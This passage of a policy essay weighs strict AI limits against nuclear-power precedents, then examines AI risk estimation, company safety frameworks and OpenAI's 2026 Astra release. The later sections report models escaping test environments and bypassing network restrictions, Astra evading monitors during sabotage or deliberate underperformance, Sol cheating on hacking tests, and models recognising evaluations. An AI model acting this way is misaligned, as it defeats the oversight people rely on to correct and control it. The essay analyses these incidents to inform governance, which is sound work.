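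Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha first put the total cost of the closures at $12 billion a year, then lowered this to between €3 billion and €8 billion in the published version (2022). The closures also made a serious accident at those reactors much less likely. One estimate of the cost of Fukushima runs from $330 billion to $750 billion. At the top of that range, closures costing $12 billion a year would have been worthwhile only if the eight closed reactors would otherwise have had such an accident at least once every 60 years or so, which is about one per 500 reactor-years. At the lowest published cost, the threshold is roughly one per 2,000 reactor-years. The world's reactors have had two accidents of the highest severity in about 20,000 reactor-years, so the closures look like a mistake even on the lowest cost estimate.

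In a 2015 survey, 81% of Germans supported the country's nuclear phase-out. Deschenes (2022) suggests in *Out of phase* that this is partly because people remember Chernobyl but can't easily trace a death from air pollution to a particular power station. Drug regulators face the same imbalance, because the victims of a bad approval are easier to identify than those of a bad refusal.

The German closures were a political decision, so a case from the Tennessee Valley in the 1980s is closer to the argument about strict rules. After Three Mile Island, the NRC inspected reactors more intensively, and in 1985 the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned utility, shut down all five of its reactors at Browns Ferry and Sequoyah. Severnini (2015), in *Nuclear Shutdown, Coal Power Generation, and Infant Health*, found that coal replaced the lost electricity one for one. A drought had left the utility's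 dams able to supply little extra power.

Severnini compared births in the 18 months before and after the shutdown. In counties where coal plants increased their output and particle pollution rose above 50 micrograms per cubic metre, babies were about 134 grams lighter than expected from the trend in unaffected counties. There was no clear effect below that level. Science News' *When coal replaces a cleaner energy source, health is on the line* describes the later published version, which reports that one Kentucky plant replaced about a quarter of the missing nuclear output and that babies born nearby were about 5% smaller. The air there still met the federal pollution limit at the time.

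But the reactors had real faults. Inspectors had recorded 652 violations at Browns Ferry in four years, and a contractor found that operators couldn't safely shut down the Sequoyah reactors in an accident. The NRC may well have been right to want them fixed. Severnini points out that if regulators had also limited pollution from the coal plants, there might have been no trade-off between nuclear safety and infant health.

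Japan's reactor shutdowns after Fukushima made electricity more expensive, so people used less of it and more of them died in very cold weather (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi 2019, as summarised by Jarvis and colleagues).

Other closures probably did less harm. When a large Californian nuclear plant closed in 2012, gas plants in the state replaced its output, according to research cited in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024). Gas causes roughly a tenth as many deaths as coal.

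### Deaths that nuclear power may have prevented

The best-known estimate of the lives nuclear power has saved comes from Kharecha and Hansen's *Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power*. They assumed that fossil fuels would otherwise have supplied all the electricity that nuclear plants generated between 1971 and 2009. Using Markandya and Wilkinson's death rates, they estimated that nuclear power had prevented 1.84 million deaths and caused about 4,900.

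Nearly all of that total depends on coal replacing nuclear power. Kharecha and Hansen assumed that coal would have replaced any reactor that produced more than 65% of its maximum output and that gas would have replaced the rest, which makes the replacement 95% coal. They defend this by arguing that coal plants resemble nuclear plants in size, cost and how steadily they run. If gas had replaced every reactor, the same death rates would give only about 180,000 deaths prevented. The rates could also be four times too high or too low. Sovacool and colleagues accused Kharecha and Hansen of singling out the worst estimates for coal. Kharecha and Hansen (2013) denied this, pointing out that they had used average rates and published the ranges.

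Makarin and colleagues found that reactor construction slowed sharply after Chernobyl, especially in democracies. They estimate that the resulting air pollution has caused the loss of 318 million years of life worldwide, but they warn readers not to take this number literally.

Makarin and colleagues found that utilities kept old reactors running past their planned retirement dates because there were fewer new ones to replace them. Incident reports show that these old reactors have more accidents, so public fear of nuclear accidents left some countries with more dangerous reactors. Producers of a riskier alternative also have an interest in strict rules for the safer technology. They found that fossil-fuel companies gave more money to American politicians after Chernobyl, and that recipients became more likely to vote against nuclear power.

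### How cheap wind and solar change the comparison

A utility that gives up on a new reactor today has better options than it would have had in 1980. According to the International Renewable Energy Agency's *Renewable Power Generation Costs in 2025* (2026), electricity cost an average of $44 per megawatt-hour from new solar farms in 2025 and $33 from new onshore wind farms. The agency also found that more than 90% of that year's large renewable projects undercut the cheapest new fossil-fuel plants in their markets (Balkan Green Energy News, 2026). Wind and solar met 99% of the growth in the world's electricity demand in 2025, according to *Clean energy pushes fossil-fuel power into reverse for ‘first time ever’* (Lempriere, 2026).

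If a solar farm replaces a planned reactor, the number of deaths barely changes. The argument that strict nuclear rules cause deaths is therefore weaker for new reactors today than for those of the 1970s and 1980s, though it still applies where a grid needs fossil fuels when it is dark or windless.

The argument that fossil fuels replace lost nuclear power remains strong for reactors that are already running. Germany more than doubled its renewable capacity between 2010 and 2017, yet its coal plants produced about as much electricity in 2017 as in 2010. Much of the new renewable power replaced nuclear power when it could have replaced coal. *Nuclear and Coal Power Generation Phaseouts Redistribute U.S. Air Quality*, a modeling study, likewise found that coal, gas and oil would fill the gap if nuclear power disappeared from the existing American grid.

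### Three conditions for harmful substitution

These cases suggest that a strict rule does more harm than good through substitution when three conditions hold:

- The rule covers the safer option and spares the riskier one.
- People who lose the safer option switch to the riskier one.
- The switch increases total harm, after counting the harm that the rule prevents.

How much switching it takes depends on how different the risks are. Suppose the safer option causes *a* deaths per unit of use and the riskier one causes *b*. A rule blocks some use of the safer option, a share *s* of that use moves to the riskier one, and the rest moves to something harmless. Total deaths rise if

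s × b > a, or s > a ÷ b

For nuclear power and coal, *a* ÷ *b* is 0.03 ÷ 25, or about 0.1%, so almost any switching to coal would make things worse. If the riskier option were only twice as dangerous, more than half of the lost use would have to move to it to have that effect.

In the Tennessee Valley, all three conditions probably held if the reactors' faults were unlikely to cause a disaster. The first would not have held if coal plants had faced a pollution limit, nor the second if hydropower had been plentiful.

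### Whether AI users would switch

The first condition already holds for some AI limits. A company's own safety framework binds only that company, and some developers have none. A law can cover every developer that sells in a market, but it can't do much about copies of a model people have already downloaded.

There is also evidence that users switch, since some American companies have adopted downloadable Chinese models. Airbnb's chief executive, for example, said in October 2025 that the company was using Qwen, a model from Alibaba. Once a company has built a model into its products, replacing it takes work, so even a temporary restriction on American models could have lasting effects.

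But these models appeal to businesses largely because they are cheap and easy to customise. Their adoption shows that businesses are willing to change models, but it doesn't show that safety rules caused them to. Rules that made American models much more expensive would probably lead businesses to switch. A filter that blocks questions about biological weapons probably wouldn't, because few businesses would notice it. Better evidence would come from cases in which a government or developer suddenly withdraws a model. Usage data from services that offer many companies' models could show where its users went, much as the German data showed which power plants ran more.

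Whether switching to a substitute increases total harm depends on the kind of harm. Coal smoke harms people no matter who uses the electricity. Some AI harms, such as bad medical advice or insecure code, are similar and would grow if ordinary users moved to a less carefully built model.

Deliberate attacks are different, because an attacker chooses a model for the help it gives. Suppose a company's online model refuses 90% of an attacker's requests, while a downloadable model gives half as much help per request but refuses none. The attacker gets five times as much help from the downloadable model and probably uses it already, so holding back the online model wouldn't make that attacker switch. A delivery company that moves its customer service to the downloadable model doesn't make an attack more likely either, unless the extra business pays for a more capable successor.

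### What a delay costs

A restriction can also do harm when nobody switches to a substitute, because it delays the benefits of a new model. In cyber defence, a model that finds software flaws well helps defenders to repair them and attackers to exploit them, so a delay holds back both. To measure the net effect, researchers could compare organisations that received early access with similar ones that didn't, counting the flaws each repaired and the break-ins each suffered. There is no AI equivalent yet of the German study, which could draw on years of hourly records and established estimates of how pollution affects health.

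An invented medical example shows what such a comparison would have to weigh. Suppose a new model would help doctors prevent 1,200 more deaths a year than the model they use now. Delaying it by six weeks would lead to about 140 more deaths. If the developer uses the time to improve safeguards against an attack that would kill 1,000 people, the delay saves lives on balance only if it lowers the chance of that attack by more than about 14 percentage points. For an attack that would kill a million, a reduction of about 0.014 percentage points is enough.

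The developer could avoid much of this loss by giving hospitals and security teams the model first. This works only if those users can keep the model from leaking, and it leaves out smaller organisations that the developer doesn't know.

### Older models and rare disasters

Delaying a new AI model often leaves people with the previous one from the same company, which is a very different substitute from coal. Models don't wear out as reactors do. By the time a successor is ready, millions of people may have used the older model, and its developer has had months to find its faults and block ways around its safeguards. The older model also usually gives an attacker less help. It will therefore often be the safer substitute where catastrophic harms are concerned, and a strict rule on new models would push people towards it. The exception is an older model with a serious flaw that the new one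 corrects, though the developer may be able to fix or withdraw the old model without releasing the new one.

Even when two AI systems do the same job, their average death rates could be a poor guide to which is safer, because a single disaster can account for most of the deaths. Dam accidents, for example, killed about 176,000 people between 1965 and 2021, and 171,000 of them died because of the failure of China's Banqiao Dam in 1975. Hydropower caused 1.3 deaths per TWh, but the rate would have been 0.04, the same as for wind, without that failure.

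A death rate calculated from the first few years of widespread AI use could be like hydropower's death rate with the Banqiao dam failure left out. It might describe everyday accidents accurately and still miss nearly all of the danger. This problem affects the comparison between nuclear power and coal less, because coal kills so many people every year that even an accident 100 times as deadly as Fukushima would leave nuclear power far safer. No AI system has a long enough safety record, or a well enough understood worst case, to support the same conclusion.

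## Whether AI risk can be estimated well enough for a number to bind

Frontier AI has no long safety record, so anyone who wants to hold a developer to a numerical limit has to calculate the risk. Reactor engineers had the same problem in the early 1970s, when there had been hardly any serious accidents to count. They used probabilistic risk assessment, which breaks a rare disaster into smaller failures that happen often enough to measure.

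### Calculating the chance of a meltdown

An event tree starts with something going wrong and follows what could happen next, depending on whether each safeguard works. A fault tree starts with the failure of a safeguard and traces back to the combinations of smaller faults that could cause it.

Suppose a reactor loses outside power once every ten years. It has two backup generators, and each fails to start 1 time in 50. If both fail, the operators have a 9 in 10 chance of restoring power before the core overheats. The fault tree gives the chance of losing both generators, and the event tree uses that to find the chance of core damage:

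- Both generators fail: 1/50 × 1/50 = 1 in 2,500
- Core damage: 1/10 × 1/2,500 × 1/10 = 1 in 250,000 a year

Engineers can estimate the chance of core damage without waiting 250,000 years, because they can count power cuts and generator failures. But the calculation assumes that the generators fail independently. If a flood or a maintenance mistake disables both of them 1 time in 500, the chance of core damage rises sixfold, to about 1 in 42,000. At Fukushima, a single tsunami flooded the backup generators of several reactors.

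The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, led by Norman Rasmussen of MIT, applied this method to two American plants and estimated the chance of a core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. In 1978 a review panel under the physicist Harold Lewis endorsed the method, but it couldn't tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low and judged that the error bounds were "greatly understated". The NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary in January 1979.

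The Three Mile Island accident happened two months later. It began with minor faults and a stuck valve, and the study had found that small leaks contributed more to the risk than the burst pipes that regulators worried about most. This helped restore the method's reputation. In 1988 the NRC asked operators to search their plants for weaknesses that could lead to a severe accident, and in 1995 it adopted a policy of using probabilistic assessment more widely to complement its older rules.

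At the rate estimated in the 1975 study, the world's reactors should have had about one core melt in their roughly 20,000 reactor-years of operation. They have had five, in three accidents: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. This is a loose test, because the study didn't cover Soviet or Japanese plants, and if the true average were one accident, three or more would still occur about 8% of the time. Even taken at face value, the record suggests the estimate was too low by a factor of three to five, which is good for a first attempt.

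Nuclear regulators also never had to rely on a numerical risk limit alone. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) compares nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines, and finds that all five combine probabilities with fixed requirements for the worst events, which apply however unlikely those events seem. AI developers can't yet offer strong guarantees that they meet such requirements. They train a model instead of assembling it from parts they designed, so they have no blueprint to check. Regulators would therefore have to rely more on a numerical limit for AI than they do for reactors, with worse data for estimating the risk.

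### A ransomware estimate, step by step

Several groups have tried to apply the method to AI. In 2025, Wisakanto and colleagues proposed systematic ways to identify and analyse AI risks, and Ziosi and colleagues describe these as an adaptation of practice in nuclear power and aviation. The most detailed numbers come from SaferAI, a French nonprofit. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine models of cyberattacks, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by leading states.

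One of them covers criminal groups of about ten people who break into medium-sized companies, steal their data, encrypt the originals and demand a ransom. Murray and his co-authors first estimated the yearly damage such groups do without help from AI. They thought the true value had a 90% chance of falling between the low and high figures below. The range for the cost of an attack is the sum of the separate ranges for ransom and recovery.

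| Factor | Low | Best estimate | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups making this kind of attack | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Attempts per group per year | 75 | 200 | 500 |
| Cost of a successful attack | $0.35 million | $0.8 million | $1.9 million |

They put the chance that an attempt succeeds at 6.4%, by multiplying the chances of getting through each step, such as gaining entry, spreading through the network and encrypting the files. The best estimate of the damage is then

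10 × 200 × 6.4% × $0.8 million = $102 million a year

Each input rests on a series of guesses. To estimate the number of groups, Murray and his co-authors started with 700 criminal teams and individuals who rent ransomware from larger gangs, a figure based on assumptions about the size of eight gangs. They assumed that 200 of the 700 were groups of about ten people, that 40% of these groups attacked companies of the right size, and that 40% of the remainder both stole and encrypted data. Finally, they assumed that 29% of the groups still left would get in through software flaws. That leaves about nine groups, which they rounded to ten.

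They estimated the number of attempts a group makes each year in three ways and settled on 200. The group's working hours allowed about 150, records of successful attacks implied 350, and a gang that needed a ransom every month to stay motivated would have to make 400.

The damage is about $1.7 million a year if every input in the table is at its low value, and $2.4 billion if every input is at its high value. The errors are unlikely to all point the same way. If they are independent, a rough calculation gives a 90% range of about $7 million to $600 million, a factor of nearly 90. That range still leaves out any error in the 6.4%.

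HSE's upper and lower risk thresholds for the public, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million, differ by a factor of 100. Suppose an estimate with the same relative uncertainty fell in the middle of that band, at 1 in 100,000. Its range would run from about 1 in 940,000, which is almost "broadly acceptable", to 1 in 11,000, which is almost "unacceptable". Even outside AI, such an estimate would give a regulator very little help in deciding how to treat the risk.

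The ransomware figure, at least, can be checked against ransom payments. On the best estimates, the ten groups would collect about $20 million a year in ransoms. If all of the roughly 3,000 people in the business collected as much per person, the world total would be about $600 million. One firm that traces cryptocurrency payments put the actual total for 2024 at $813 million. The check covers only ransoms, which are a fifth of the estimated damage, but it makes a 100-fold error look unlikely.

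### What experts add, and where they disagree

The next step is to estimate how AI changes each factor. No records exist for this, so Murray and his co-authors used expert elicitation, a structured way of collecting judgements. An earlier SaferAI study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), points out that the NRC uses elicitation to estimate risks at nuclear plants.

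The experts saw tasks of increasing difficulty from two sets of hacking tests, Cybench and BountyBench. For each task, they estimated a quantity such as how many groups would attack, or how likely those groups would be to gain entry, if criminals had an AI that could solve the task. They gave a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two values. They then discussed their reasons in a workshop and answered again. SaferAI approached 43 specialists, and nine agreed to take part. The ransomware risk model alone needed about 50 such estimates from each expert, so for the other eight risk models a language model simulated five different experts.

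In seven of the nine risk models, the best AI of late 2025 increased the expected damage. But for the ransomware model, which has estimates from both human and simulated experts, the human experts expected a much larger increase, in places more than ten times as large. The two groups nearly agreed about the chance of success at each step, with an average difference of under 6%. They disagreed about quantities such as the number of attackers and the cost of an attack, which were also where the human experts differed most among themselves. These quantities depend mostly on what criminals and victims will do, so better tests of AI models won't settle the disagreement.

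Some of the results probably come from the method. Expected damage fell in two models, one for espionage and one for ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts explained that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers. But their ranges were also narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's, which removed some of the very bad outcomes and lowered the average. One human expert apparently overlooked the baseline and gave a figure that was a third of it.

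Suppose a regulator allowed an AI model to add up to $100 million a year to ransomware damage. If the estimate from simulated experts was $50 million and the estimate from human experts was $500 million, the AI model would be within the limit on the first estimate and at five times the limit on the second. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They think their risk models are more useful for comparisons, such as which steps of an attack AI helps with most, and therefore where defenders should spend their money.

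Their models also assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI and that defenders don't improve. Stronger safeguards would lower the estimates, which also don't account for completely new kinds of attack. The estimates go out of date quickly too. In late 2025 the leading models could solve about 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench. By August 2026 OpenAI had preliminary evidence that its forthcoming Astra model might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in its framework, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. SaferAI's scale stops at an AI that can solve every task in both tests, so it can't distinguish between models beyond that point.

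### When a rough number is enough

An uncertain estimate can still settle a decision if it is far enough from the limit. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists in biology and biosecurity about the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. Their median estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems, and fell to 0.4% if AI companies also had strong safeguards and suppliers of synthetic DNA had to screen their orders.

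The hypothetical limit used earlier allowed a model to add 1 in 10,000, or 0.01 percentage points, to the yearly chance of a much smaller attack. The specialists estimated that AI without safeguards would add 1.2 percentage points, 120 times the limit. If that estimate were ten times too high, the added risk would still be 12 times the limit, so a regulator could require safeguards without knowing the risk precisely. With safeguards, the estimate was 0.1 percentage points, and the same tenfold error would put the added risk exactly at the limit, so nobody could tell whether the model passed.

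The forecast is based on less evidence than the ransomware figure, because deliberate epidemics are so rare that specialists have almost no cases to learn from. A median also doesn't show how much they disagree. The forecast is better evidence that safeguards are worth having than of how much risk would remain with them in place.

### Loss of control

Past attacks give misuse estimates a starting point, though a poor one. There is no comparable record of AI systems permanently escaping human control, and the personal estimates quoted earlier, such as Hubinger's, don't come from a model whose steps others could check.

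Nuclear regulators learned from near misses when they had few accidents. From 1979 the NRC analysed faults at working plants to see which remaining safeguards would also have had to fail before the core was damaged. AI companies have had near misses too, when models escaped from test environments. Investigators can count these escapes, but they also need to estimate the chance that an escape leads to a catastrophe. The equivalent estimate is easier for a reactor because the remaining safeguards are pumps and valves with known failure rates, while the outcome of an escape depends on what the model is trying to do and how well it can do it.

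If a system behaves well in 3,000 independent trials, a statistician can be 95% confident that it misbehaves in fewer than 1 in 1,000 similar cases. But a model, unlike a valve, may recognise that it is being tested and behave well only then. The 3,000 trials would then be almost no evidence of how it behaves in use. OpenAI's training guidelines call for tracking whether models recognise tests and adjust their behaviour, according to 卜's Chinese news report *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. If a model deliberately did badly on hacking tests, any estimate of misuse risk based on its scores would also be too low.

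Loss of control is currently poorly suited to a numerical threshold because a developer could defend almost any figure. An estimate could still help show which assumption matters most.

### Capability thresholds, tiers and safety cases

Capability thresholds are the usual substitute for risk estimates. They are easier to apply, but someone still has to judge how much danger a given ability brings. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets thresholds at levels "associated with meaningful increases in risk of severe harm", which is a risk estimate without a number. Murray and his co-authors object that a company using this approach can't tell how much its safeguards reduce the risk, or whether the reduction is enough. Testing abilities one at a time can also miss dangers that come from combining them.

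Another option is to sort risks into broad categories. Touzet and colleagues give the example of Britain's National Risk Register, which places pandemics, cyberattacks and other threats on a grid of likelihood and impact. Categories avoid false precision but don't remove the uncertainty. An estimate that could be wrong by a factor of ten may belong in more than one category.

The most ambitious alternative is the safety case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe it as an organised argument, built to withstand scrutiny, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A developer might claim that a model can't cause a catastrophe during training because it can't leave its test environment, and that monitors would catch it in time if it did. Each claim needs its own evidence, so a critic can challenge a specific step in the argument, which is harder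 when the developer gives only a single overall probability.

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which sets out early guidelines. OpenAI argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage at which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because each new level of ability brings complexity that makes them hard to build as rigorously as in aviation or nuclear power.

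Under the proposed process, the safety case would cover the model's alignment training, its containment and the monitoring of its behaviour. A colleague outside the team that wrote it would then prepare a dissenting report to identify flaws in the argument and assess the risk separately. Senior leaders would review both documents, and any one of them could veto the training run. Training would pause automatically if staff didn't respond in time to a high-priority alert. The company would also have to be ready to pause every affected run if someone discovered a problem, such as a new security flaw, that could invalidate the safety case.

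These are useful checks on a weak argument, and several of them work without a risk estimate. A pause after an unanswered alert, for example, depends on how much time has passed. But the leaders who hold the vetoes still have to decide how safe is safe enough, and two of them could read the same document and disagree. Touzet and colleagues add that safety cases aren't meant to cover every route to harm or to estimate how likely each one is. They want risk models to supply evidence for safety cases rather than be replaced by them.

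A safety case can also repeat the mistake in the generator example. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, describes "defense in depth", with contained environments during research, close monitoring when staff use a model, and further protections after release. Suppose three such layers would each miss a dangerous action 1 time in 10. All three would miss it 1 time in 1,000 if they fail independently, but 1 time in 10 if the same skill at deception defeats them all. A reviewer needs to know which figure is closer to the truth, and that is a question about probability even if the safety case contains no numbers.

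### Who makes the estimate

A developer who wants to stay under a binding limit can easily get a low estimate from a model with many uncertain inputs. In the ransomware example, a developer could assume 5 groups instead of 10, 100 attempts instead of 200, and $0.4 million per attack instead of $0.8 million, all within the published ranges. Lowering the chance of success at each of the nine uncertain steps by about 7% would roughly halve the overall chance. Together, these changes would cut the estimate from $102 million a year to between $6 million and $7 million without any single assumption looking dishonest.

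Outside assessors are the usual remedy. Touzet and colleagues suggest one arrangement in which developers would build the risk models, independent experts would audit them, and regulators would compare the results with a preset limit. Companies have moved slowly towards outside scrutiny. An early edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that, in the three policies it compared, companies said only that they intended to explore oversight by third parties or boards. OpenAI's 2026 guidelines go further and require that auditors have enough access to verify a safety case.

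Access that a company grants can also become harder to use. Shortly after OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, they wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that their firing had made former colleagues afraid to work openly with outside experts. Wang had co-led the company's safety case programme, and Korbak had been the technical contact for METR during an incident investigation. This is one side of a dispute, but it shows why an assessor would want a legal right to obtain information and speak with staff.

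Assessors need expertise as well as access, and SaferAI's difficulty in recruiting people who understood both AI and hacking suggests that there may not be enough qualified assessors. They also can't supply data that doesn't exist, but they can challenge the range around an estimate, as the Lewis panel did. This matters more if the limit applies to the top of the range. With uncertainty as wide as in the ransomware model, a developer's central estimate would then have to be no more than about a ninth of the limit. Better evidence would narrow the range and allow a higher central estimate, but a developer could also narrow the range by claiming more confidence than it had. The assessors would therefore have to set the range themselves, or at least be able to reject one that was too narrow.

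## Whether limits on frontier AI have tightened or loosened in practice

Outside assessors can correct a risk estimate, but they can't judge whether a model is safe enough until someone states how much risk is acceptable, which almost nobody in AI has done. During 2026 leading developers strengthened their safeguards and delayed several models, often after security incidents, but their written limits stayed vague and some became weaker. The delays lasted weeks, and at least one company released a model while important questions about its safety were unresolved. So far, limits on AI seem more likely to let serious danger through than to block useful technology, though the evidence either way is limited.

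### What company frameworks promise

SaferAI's *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scores 12 companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The paper also scores an imaginary company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion.

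| Area | Median score | Score for copying the best practices |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

A company could score three times the median by adopting measures that its competitors have already promised, so the low scores are hard to attribute only to criteria that are too demanding for a young industry. Governance measures need no new science, yet the gap is widest there. The median company scored zero for having an executive in charge of risk, and seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit.

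Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance. Many thresholds use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable test for when a model has crossed them. Companies also tend to write that they "may consider" major steps such as pausing development, and often don't make clear who could order a pause.

SaferAI found that some companies weakened their commitments or made them less specific when they revised their frameworks, without clearly justifying the change. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a company dropped a safeguard because it didn't work or because it was inconvenient. The study predates Anthropic's February 2026 policy rewrite, so Anthropic's 34% score applies to the older version, in which the limit on absolute risk was still binding.

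These scores measure what companies promise, not what they do, so a careful company that wrote little down could score lower than a careless one that copied a good policy. SaferAI also gave credit for having a commitment without judging how good it was, and acknowledges that scoring involves subjective judgement. It scored companies against the framework by Campos and colleagues, at least two of whom also worked on the study, so another organisation might have chosen different criteria.

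### OpenAI's Critical threshold

OpenAI's handling of its Astra model shows how one of these promises worked in practice. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model is "Critical" for cybersecurity if, without human help, it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

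At the time, OpenAI hadn't specified what safeguards a Critical model would need, and it promised to halt further development of any such model until it had. The safeguards would have to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It didn't say how small the risk had to be. An internal advisory group would make a recommendation, which OpenAI's leaders could approve or reject under the oversight of a board committee.

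According to OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance*, its models' scores on a set of hacking challenges rose from 27% to 76% between August and November 2025. In February 2026 the company released the first model it treated as "High", the level below Critical. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it couldn't rule out that Astra was Critical.

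OpenAI then paused any work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, and continued the rest. This may have been consistent with its promise, since it hadn't yet decided that Astra was Critical and had begun to specify stronger safeguards. But the framework's wording was unclear about whether a model that was only possibly Critical should trigger a halt. OpenAI didn't decide whether Astra was Critical for another 25 days.

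On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI concluded that its model Astra was Critical. Astra had scored 100% on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 flaws disclosed more recently. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had known about. In tests led by experts, it broke out of a well-protected browser and gained full control of an operating system.

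In the same post, OpenAI judged that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. Its main evidence came from two comparisons with Sol:

- When testers tried to trick the models into giving forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%.
- When testers set very hard hacking tasks and left a tempting way to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems, Sol tried to cheat in 56% of tests and Astra in none.

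These are large improvements, but OpenAI didn't say what results would have been bad enough to stop the release. If each attempt to trick Astra were independent, an attacker who tried ten times would have about a 59% chance of getting past its refusals at least once. Other safeguards, such as automatic filters and account monitoring, might still stop the attack. OpenAI didn't estimate how likely severe harm was with all these safeguards in place, so nobody outside the company can check whether it had "sufficiently minimized" the risk.

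OpenAI had described many of its new safeguards in August, but it published its requirements for a Critical model at the same time as its conclusion that Astra met them. Koessler and colleagues' argument for setting a limit in advance applies here. OpenAI may have judged Astra fairly, but outsiders had no earlier standard against which to check its decision.

### Releasing a model that is harder to monitor

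OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after its first warning. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that only a small group of testers would initially have access to the model's most advanced hacking abilities. This limit reduces the risk from ordinary users while letting some defenders look for flaws.

OpenAI acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol because it had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to reveal misconduct there. The company had not solved this problem. When testers told Astra to evade OpenAI's monitors, it sometimes succeeded, including while committing sabotage or deliberately doing badly on a test.

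OpenAI replied that Astra also behaved better. In a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks from inside the company, it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. But if a model is better at hiding misbehaviour, some of that drop could be because monitors missed more of it. OpenAI found the evasion largely in tests where it instructed the model to evade monitoring, so evasion may not have affected the result much. Monitoring is one of the main safeguards against unauthorised actions, and it had still become less reliable for the model where it was most needed.

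### What the pauses and safeguards cost

OpenAI paused some training after a security incident in July. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models intended for release. The largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. OpenAI wrote that the new security measures had brought "great cost and delays" to its research but didn't give a total.

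It did give a figure for monitoring, which adds roughly 20% to the computing used to run the monitored models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) calls this "a fifth of the machine", but monitoring's share of all computing must be smaller. If the monitored models used 40% of a company's computing, for example, monitoring would add 8% to the total.

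The extra monitoring seems to have been worthwhile. Constantin reports that OpenAI hadn't been monitoring the model responsible for the July incident because it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI didn't find out about the incident for a week, according to Fortune (2026). When another model got around its network restrictions on 20 September, monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes and human reviewers received it three minutes later, according to the Chinese newspaper 北京商报 (*OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练*, 2026). Two incidents can't establish a trend, but staff have a much better chance of limiting the damage when they find out within minutes.

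The September incident led to a second pause, which lasted until 1 October, according to OpenAI's November account of how it manages risk. 北京商报 reports that the pause covered training, evaluation and some other internal work, that customers kept their access to ChatGPT, and that OpenAI abandoned the affected training run. That month OpenAI also held back a newer version of Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against the risk of unauthorised behaviour.

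OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including defensive security work and long tasks unrelated to hacking. It expected more interruptions at launch than it ultimately wanted, and planned to adjust the safeguards afterwards. Unlike a nuclear operator, OpenAI is free to remove safeguards it finds wasteful, though this freedom also lets it remove useful ones.

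### Rewriting the rules while applying them

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it would change the Preparedness Framework to better cover risks during training and to suit more capable models. The announcement came just as OpenAI was making its most important decision yet under the existing framework. In late September it was still working on a framework that would formally require the safety documents it had proposed for training runs.

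Some of the new rules are precise. The Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) describes those OpenAI published in November. OpenAI trains models without an internet connection, automatically stops a job if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, and can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. An inspector could test each of these measures. They limit what a model can do during training without requiring anyone to estimate the chance of a catastrophe, but they don't help anyone decide whether the remaining risk is worth taking.

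OpenAI now wants companies to share such limits. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the company argue for limiting how far superintelligence exceeds human abilities. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each threshold. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that the first check would concern how well people can monitor a model, but that OpenAI has not specified the threshold or how developers would pass the check. These details matter because OpenAI released Astra even though it had become harder to monitor.

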